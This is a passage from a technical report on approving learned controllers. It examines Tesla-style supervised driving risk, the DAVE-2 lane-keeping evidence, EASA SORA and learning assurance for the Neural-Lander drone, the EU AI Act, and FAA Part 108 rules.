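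The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, opposes the broader trend. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) criticises new UN standards that permit previously restricted features, and calls the resulting "Level 2++" technology risky. The main argument against this kind of system is that people are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right. Suppose a system makes one dangerous error every 1,000 miles and its drivers catch 99 percent of them. That leaves ten uncaught errors per million miles. Now suppose engineers make the system ten times better, but drivers relax and catch only 80 percent:

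100 errors · 0.20 = 20 uncaught errors per million miles

The better system is twice as dangerous.

Tesla can reply that its collision figures already include real drivers' lapses and still show fewer collisions. This is a good answer for the versions and drivers in the data, but it is less convincing for the next version, or for drivers who have stopped worrying after three years of using the system. Driver monitoring has to cover these cases, so an authority should want to know how often and how quickly the in-car camera detects an inattentive driver. NHTSA found that the system failed to warn drivers in glare and dust, and those failures matter especially under this legal route.

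The wider UN standards for driver assistance may eventually make exemptions like Tesla's unnecessary, but they would not make FSD an automated driving system. For FSD to qualify as one, Tesla would need a safety case that does not rely on a driver to correct its errors.

### DAVE-2 as a lane-keeping function

DAVE-2 could not qualify for approval as an automated driving system, because it does not control speed or braking and so cannot bring the car to a safe stop. At most, it could qualify for supervised lane keeping, for example on motorways in dry weather and daylight, with the driver or a separate system controlling the speed.

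For such a function, a simple limit on the steering would do more for safety than most further training. If the car has 0.67 metres of room on each side and the driver needs 1.5 seconds to react, an unwanted sideways acceleration must stay below

2 · 0.67 / 1.5² ≈ 0.6 m/s²

At 30 metres per second, a bend with a radius of 1,500 metres requires a lateral acceleration of 0.6 m/s². A limiter set to that value would therefore allow gentle motorway bends at this speed and block anything sharper. The limiter would need the car's speed, which the network doesn't have.

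The protection is complete only on straight road. In a left-hand bend with a 1,500-metre radius, the network could still command an equally strong curve to the right. The error would be 1.2 m/s², and the car would use up its room in about 1.1 seconds, before the driver reacted. A lower limit would reduce the error but would also rule out more bends, so the safety case would still need evidence about the network itself.

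Some of that evidence would take little time to produce, such as a written ODD and a comparison of warped images with real ones, but evidence about rare conditions would take far longer.

| Claim | Existing evidence | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions of use are clear, and the car can tell when it leaves them | None; the designers stated no ODD | A written ODD, and a tested way to detect rain, darkness or the end of the motorway |
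| The training data cover those conditions | About 72 hours of driving, mostly in New Jersey, plus artificial off-centre images | Hours of data for each condition, checks of the labels, and real recoveries at motorway speed |
| The car stays in its lane in ordinary conditions | About 98 percent autonomy on a typical drive; ten motorway miles without a takeover | Measured lane position on repeated drives; about 3,000 miles without a takeover to show fewer than one per 1,000 miles |
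| The network steers by the road and not by chance cues | A 2017 study in which shifting the important image regions changed the steering as expected, as a median over 200 images | The worst cases, and tests with tar seams, shadows and old lane markings |
| Glare and haze do not push the steering beyond the tolerance | None for DAVE-2; computed bounds for similar networks at 20 miles per hour in simulation | Bounds for DAVE-2 at motorway speed, checked against real images |
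| Simulated results predict results on the road | None published | The same routes driven in both, including drives that go wrong |
| The driver can correct a wrong command in time | A safety driver took over during the trials | A steering limiter, driver monitoring, and reaction times of ordinary drivers |
| Hardware faults cannot cause a dangerous turn | None published | An ISO 26262 analysis, checksums for the weights, and a safe response to a failed camera |
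| A retrained network is at least as safe as the old one | None published | A fixed set of tests for every version, with pass marks set in advance |

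## What approval of a learned drone-landing controller requires

An authority approves a car's design once, and the car may then drive anywhere within its stated conditions. For a small drone, the requirements depend mostly on the flight. Neural-Lander's 1.47-kilogram drone could fly over an empty field without permission, but the regulator might have to examine its design before it could fly over a busy city centre. A company that wants to land drones with a learned controller therefore has to decide where and over whom they will fly before it can work out what evidence it needs.

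### Three categories of flight

European rules divide drone flights into three categories. In the open category, the operator needs no authorisation as long as the drone weighs less than 25 kilograms, stays within the pilot's sight and within 120 metres of the ground, keeps away from crowds and drops nothing. The certified category is regulated much like airline aviation and includes any flight that carries people. Most other flights, including nearly all deliveries beyond the pilot's sight, fall into the specific category, where the operator applies to a national authority for authorisation, usually with a risk assessment.

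The standard method is the specific operations risk assessment (SORA), a ten-step procedure in EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). It aims for fewer than one death per million flight hours among uninvolved people on the ground. The operator looks up a ground risk class, from 1 to 10, based on the drone's size, its top speed and how many people live below. Parachutes and other precautions lower the class. The operator then combines the resulting class with a rating for the risk of hitting other aircraft to get a specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL) from I to VI.

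The SAIL determines who has to vouch for the design. At SAIL I to III, the authority may accept a statement from the designer. At SAIL IV, EASA has to verify the design and issue a report. SAIL V and VI require a type certificate, the kind of approval an airliner needs. If the ground risk class is still above 7 after all precautions, the flight belongs in the certified category. EASA's *Executive Director Decision 2019/021/R* (2019) describes these means of compliance as non-binding, so operators may propose others.

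### A delivery to a garden

A hypothetical delivery drone that is 2 metres across, can fly at 30 metres per second and serves a suburb with 3,000 people per square kilometre has a ground risk class of 6. If few other aircraft use the airspace, the flight is SAIL V and the drone needs a type certificate. If the drone has a parachute whose performance and supporting evidence both reach SORA's medium level, the class drops by one and the flight drops to SAIL IV. If both reach the high level, the class drops by two and the flight drops to SAIL III. EASA still has to verify the parachute at SAIL III, but the authority may accept the designer's own statement about the landing controller.

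This result is odd because a parachute is useless during the landing. A drone that loses power 4 metres up hits the ground in 0.9 seconds, too soon for a parachute to open and slow it. The parachute makes the cruise safer, but the resulting lower class also reduces scrutiny of a network that matters most in the last metre.

The population figure also suits cruising better than landing. For flights up to 152 metres high, EASA suggests maps with 200-by-200-metre squares. In the example, an average square holds 120 people, most of them indoors. But if one person stands within 5 metres of the landing spot, the local density is about 12,700 people per square kilometre, which would put the drone in class 7. The exposure lasts only seconds, so the average is reasonable for a motor failure that could happen at any time, but a landing controller's errors are concentrated in those seconds.

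SORA's target protects only uninvolved people, so it may not cover the customer. Someone who knows the risk and explicitly agrees to take part counts as involved. A child who climbs over the fence to look at the drone is uninvolved, so a safety argument for garden deliveries would need a way to detect that child, which Neural-Lander does not have.

The SAIL also limits how often a drone may lose control. In the model behind SORA, each higher SAIL cuts the permitted rate tenfold, to about one loss of control in 1,000 flight hours at SAIL III. If each flight takes ten minutes and ends in one landing, that is one loss in 6,000 flights. Failures of motors, batteries and navigation also count toward this limit. If the landing controller is allowed a tenth of the total, it may fail once in 60,000 landings. Demonstrating this at 95 percent confidence would take about 180,000 landings without a failure.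 For comparison, Amazon tested its revised drone software in just over 5,000 flights.

EASA counts any unplanned flight termination as a loss of control, even inside the permitted area, so the two Amazon drones that switched off in the air would both count. A planned response that returns the drone to normal flight does not count, so the ship-deck drone's aborted landings would use battery charge but none of the failure budget.

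SORA grades a precaution by how well it works or how good the evidence for it is, whichever is weaker, so an excellent network with poor evidence gets no higher a grade than a poor network. This seems right for learned controllers, because nobody can judge their quality by reading them.

### What DO-178C leaves open

DO-178C sets the amount of work required on aircraft software by the harm a failure could do, from Level A (failures that could destroy an aircraft) to Level E (failures with no effect on safety). Drones in the specific category may face lighter requirements. EUROCAE, the European body that writes aviation equipment standards, presents a draft on the minimum software processes for that category in *Open Consultation for ED-356* (2026). Unmanned Airspace's *EASA finalises means of compliance for SAIL III* describes guidance for drones that need no certificate, on subjects such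 as the flight manual, structures and configuration control.

Requirements can take an engineer a long way into Neural-Lander. Start with a touchdown speed below 1 metre per second, the limit that Liu and colleagues use, and a planned speed of 0.5. The controller may then be wrong by at most 0.5 metres per second. With the invented gains from the stability example, the velocity error settles to at most 2/3.5 times the largest force error, which gives

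largest permitted force error = 0.5 · 3.5 / 2 = 0.875 newtons

A velocity sensor error of 0.05 metres per second uses up 0.2 newtons of the error allowance, leaving about 0.67 newtons for the network. An engineer can trace this remaining allowance back to the touchdown limit, but no one can do the same for DAVE-2's steering.

The next step is to show that the weights meet the 0.67-newton requirement. DO-178C doesn't help much with this because, as with DAVE-2, the code can be correct while the weights are wrong. The standard does cover parameter data, which are numbers that developers store apart from the code and have to verify. Developers can verify the drone's mass, for example, by putting the drone on a scale, but they can't check a single network weight that way. EASA (2026) acknowledges this limit of requirements-based development in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities.

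### Learning assurance, step by step

Learning assurance is meant to fill this gap. EASA published objectives for it in its March 2024 Concept Paper on machine learning, and describes them as a first usable set, not definitive guidance. The work starts with describing the network's task and ends with testing the finished aircraft.

**Operating domain.** EASA distinguishes the conditions in which the whole system works from those in which the network works. For the system, the conditions might be a flat pad and wind below 8 metres per second. For Neural-Lander's network, they are limits on 12 inputs: one for height, three for velocity, four for tilt and four for the motor commands. Limiting each input separately is not enough, because the training data may not cover every combination. The training flights included heights of 5 centimetres and vertical speeds of 1 metre per second, but the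 pilot probably did not descend that fast so close to the ground. The developers must either exclude that combination or collect data on it. They also have to list conditions that the network cannot sense, such as a sloping pad or a heavy parcel, and decide who checks them.

The data must be correct and represent the whole domain. Neural-Lander's labels may be incorrect because engineers calculate the force f_a instead of measuring it. If their simple model overestimates thrust by 1 percent, every label for a hovering drone is wrong by about 0.14 newtons, a fifth of the permitted error. Testing the network on data with the same mistake would not reveal it.

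The developers also need to keep test data separate from training data. At 100 measurements a second, a drone descending at 0.5 metres per second moves only 5 millimetres between measurements. If a program assigns measurements to the two sets at random, nearly every test measurement has an almost identical neighbour in the training set, and the network scores better than it would on new flights. The developers should instead assign whole flights to one set or the other, preferably using test flights from other days and with other batteries.

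**Training.** Developers have to record the data, the network's layout, the cap on its Lipschitz constant and the rule for ending training, so that someone else can repeat the process. They also have to justify these choices, because a network that is too simple can't follow the steep rise of ground effect near the floor, and one that is too flexible also learns the sensor noise. EASA lists this trade-off among the main challenges. Shi and colleagues' flights with simpler models would provide part of the justification.

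In model verification, the developers check whether the trained network's error stays within the 0.67-newton limit on flights that were not in its training data. The number of landings matters more than the number of measurements. A landing at 0.5 metres per second yields about 40 measurements in the last 20 centimetres, but they all share the same air, battery and approach. If the error stays within the limit throughout 300 test landings, the developers can be 95 percent confident that it exceeds the limit in fewer than 1 percent of similar landings.

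Other checks need no flying. The cap on the Lipschitz constant limits the effect of a faulty reading. For example, with a cap of 10 newtons per metre, a height error of 1 centimetre changes the prediction by at most 0.1 newtons. Bound propagation could also prove that the correction never exceeds a set limit, such as 3 newtons, within the domain. This calculation is far easier than for a camera image because the network is small and has only 12 inputs. Such a bound limits how much harm the network can do, but it can't show that a prediction of 2 newtons is right.

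**Implementation.** The trained network then moves to the flight computer. If that computer stores numbers less precisely, the network's predictions can change. Dividing an output range of −4 to 4 newtons into 256 steps makes each step about 0.03 newtons, which would be harmless, but rounding errors inside the network can add up. Valot and colleagues avoid this problem for their helicopter network by requiring an exact match with the original. Predictions also have to arrive on time, because Neural-Lander's calculation already uses an outdated motor command and a delay makes it older.

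**Integration.** The last step is to test the network together with the real sensors, motors and landing logic. Some faults appear only at this stage because they come from how the parts interact, even when each part works as designed. For example, if a monitor detects that the network is unreliable and switches off a 1-newton correction all at once, the controller commands 1 newton more thrust and the drone accelerates upwards at about 0.7 m/s² during the landing.

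If flights after release show that worn rotors have changed the forces, the developers can retrain the network, but they must repeat every step from model verification onwards. For a network this small, most of that work is flying. An automated test rig would be worth building before the first approval.

### EASA's two documents and the industry draft

None of this is yet a binding requirement for drones. On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a formal proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. Unmanned Airspace reports that it covers supervised and unsupervised learning, human factors and ethics, and that reinforcement learning would come later. Public comments closed in March 2026. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal, planned for 2026, is to apply this general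 framework to individual areas of aviation.

EASA sorts AI by how much a human is involved, and the November proposal covers only the lower levels of automation. The landing examples in this table are invented.

| Level | EASA's description | Landing example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | sorting flight recordings afterwards |
| 1 | assists a human | showing a pilot how much extra lift to expect |
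| 2 | acts automatically under human oversight | landing while a pilot watches and can abort |
| 3 | operates with little or no human intervention | landing alone in a garden |

The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2. Level 3 is covered only by Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, dated 3 June 2026. According to EASA (2026), it adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems built on explicit rules and logic) and operations in which the human user is remote or absent. Comments were due by 12 August. A concept paper describes what EASA is likely to expect from applicants, but complying with it does not guarantee approval.

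Two industry bodies, EUROCAE and SAE, are jointly drafting a standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) gives the full title as "Process Standard for Development and Certification Approval of Aeronautical Products Implementing AI". The consultation on the draft ran from August to mid-September 2025. A process standard sets out how developers should organise and document their work. It can't establish whether 0.67 newtons is the right limit, so developers would still have to make the argument from touchdown speed to force error. Its main benefit would be a shared list of required evidence, so that each company doesn't have to negotiate one with the regulator from scratch.

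### How the AI Act reaches a drone

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI, including data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. These requirements apply to drones indirectly, through Article 108 of the Act, which amends the EU's main aviation law (*Article 108*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). It requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules about AI that serves as a safety component. The amendments cover Articles 57 and 58 of the aviation law, under which the Commission makes rules for drones.

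A drone maker therefore deals with aviation authorities under aviation rules and doesn't need separate AI Act approval for its landing network. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to the Act's high-risk requirements. The duty to "take into account" those requirements is loose, which may be helpful, because the Act's requirement for human oversight would be hard to apply literally to a drone that lands alone. The wording leaves EASA room to accept a monitor or a remote operator instead.

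A law called the Digital Omnibus on AI changed some of these arrangements on 27 July 2026, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the Omnibus extended the duty to seven more articles of the aviation law, as a technical correction, and left the existing aviation authorities in charge. The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk obligations for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament. That date matters less for drones, because their obligations depend on when the Commission adopts the aviation rules.

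### The American route

In the United States, too, the rules depend on the operation. Part 107 of the aviation regulations lets people fly drones under 55 pounds within the pilot's sight, and flying farther has required a waiver or other special permission. Companies paid to deliver parcels beyond the pilot's sight also need an air carrier certificate under Part 135, the rules for small charter airlines. Seven drone operators have one, according to FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026).

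The FAA wants to replace much of this with Part 108, a set of rules for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that the White House's regulatory office has been reviewing the final version since 10 July 2026, and that the legal deadline for issuing it is 7 December. The FAA estimates that deliveries under the new rules will begin one to two years after publication, because industry first has to write standards and the FAA has to accept them.

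Under the proposal, according to Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*, a manufacturer would use those standards to show that its drone meets performance requirements, and would then get an "airworthiness acceptance" instead of traditional certification. Approval of a learned controller would depend heavily on which standards the FAA accepts. ASTM F3269, which lets designers pair an unassured network with assured monitors and backups, is an obvious candidate.

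EASA is writing a general account of what makes a learned component trustworthy and will then apply it to each kind of aircraft, while the FAA's drone proposal starts from what the aircraft has to do. The FAA's approach could be quicker for a controller like Neural-Lander, whose touchdown speed and position are easy to measure. But performance tests of a practical size can't reveal an error that occurs once in 60,000 landings. Although the evidence EASA wants about data and training is indirect, it may expose a gap, such as missing data on fast descents, before that gap causes a crash.

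### Where Neural-Lander fits

In the suburb from the delivery example, Neural-Lander's drone would start in ground risk class 5. It is probably too light to break through a roof, so if most people below are indoors, the class drops to 4. In quiet airspace, that leads to SAIL III, at which the authority may accept the designer's statement. The legal requirements for this drone are therefore fairly low, and a careful designer would want better evidence than the legal minimum.

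The network's type of machine learning fits EASA's November 2025 proposal well. It was trained by supervised learning, with a calculated force for each recorded state, and its weights stay fixed in flight. The ship-deck drone's network was trained by reinforcement learning, so it would not be covered until the later extension.

The level of automation is the harder problem because it depends on the people around the drone, not on the network. A landing by the same network is Level 2 if a pilot is watching and Level 3, outside the November proposal, if nobody is. Even Level 2 is doubtful near the ground. If a pilot needs 1.5 seconds to react and the drone descends at 0.5 metres per second, the pilot can't stop anything that goes wrong in the last 75 centimetres, where ground effect is strongest. EASA warns that putting a human in the loop is not enough by itself. An accurate application would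 treat the last metre as Level 3 and rely on an automatic monitor there.

In a 2024 roadmap, the FAA distinguished learned AI, which stops changing before it enters service, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. Neural-Fly falls between the two because its coefficients change in flight but its network does not. Engineers have used adaptive controllers for decades, so an authority could reasonably treat the network as a learned component and the coefficients as conventional adaptive control. This approach would not suit a drone that retrained its whole network between flights, because each flight would begin with weights that nobody had verified.

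The evidence for a version of Neural-Lander that lands outdoors near people is now as follows. The force limit and the number of landings come from the worked examples above.

| Claim | Existing evidence | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Learning error: the predicted force is never wrong by more than 0.67 newtons | Predictions close to the measured forces in hovering flight; a capped Lipschitz constant | The value of the cap; errors on separate landing flights, especially in the last 20 centimetres; a limit on how sharply the true force can change |
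| Sensing: the drone knows its height, speed and tilt accurately enough | Seventeen motion-capture cameras in a laboratory | The same landings with onboard sensors, in rain, dust and darkness; a second way to detect touchdown; detection of people on the pad |
| Wind: the drone lands safely in any wind within its stated limit | None for Neural-Lander; Neural-Fly flew in winds of up to 12.1 metres per second, but its network does not receive height | Landings in measured gusts and beside buildings; a way to recognise wind above the limit |
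| Actuator limits: the motors can always deliver the thrust and tilt that the controller commands | The proof assumes it; Neural-Swarm2 plans paths that respect thrust limits | Thrust margins with a low battery, worn rotors and a parcel; a proof that includes the attitude controller |
| Onboard computing: the flight computer gives the same predictions as the trained network, on time | Neural-Swarm2's predictions run in real time on a small microcontroller | A comparison of outputs on the actual flight computer; the longest possible calculation time; a safe response to a late prediction |
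| Failure rate: the landing controller causes a loss of control in fewer than one landing in 60,000 | Ten landings without a reported failure, which allow a rate of up to 26 percent | About 180,000 landings without a failure, or fewer combined with a verified monitor and backup; new evidence after each retraining |
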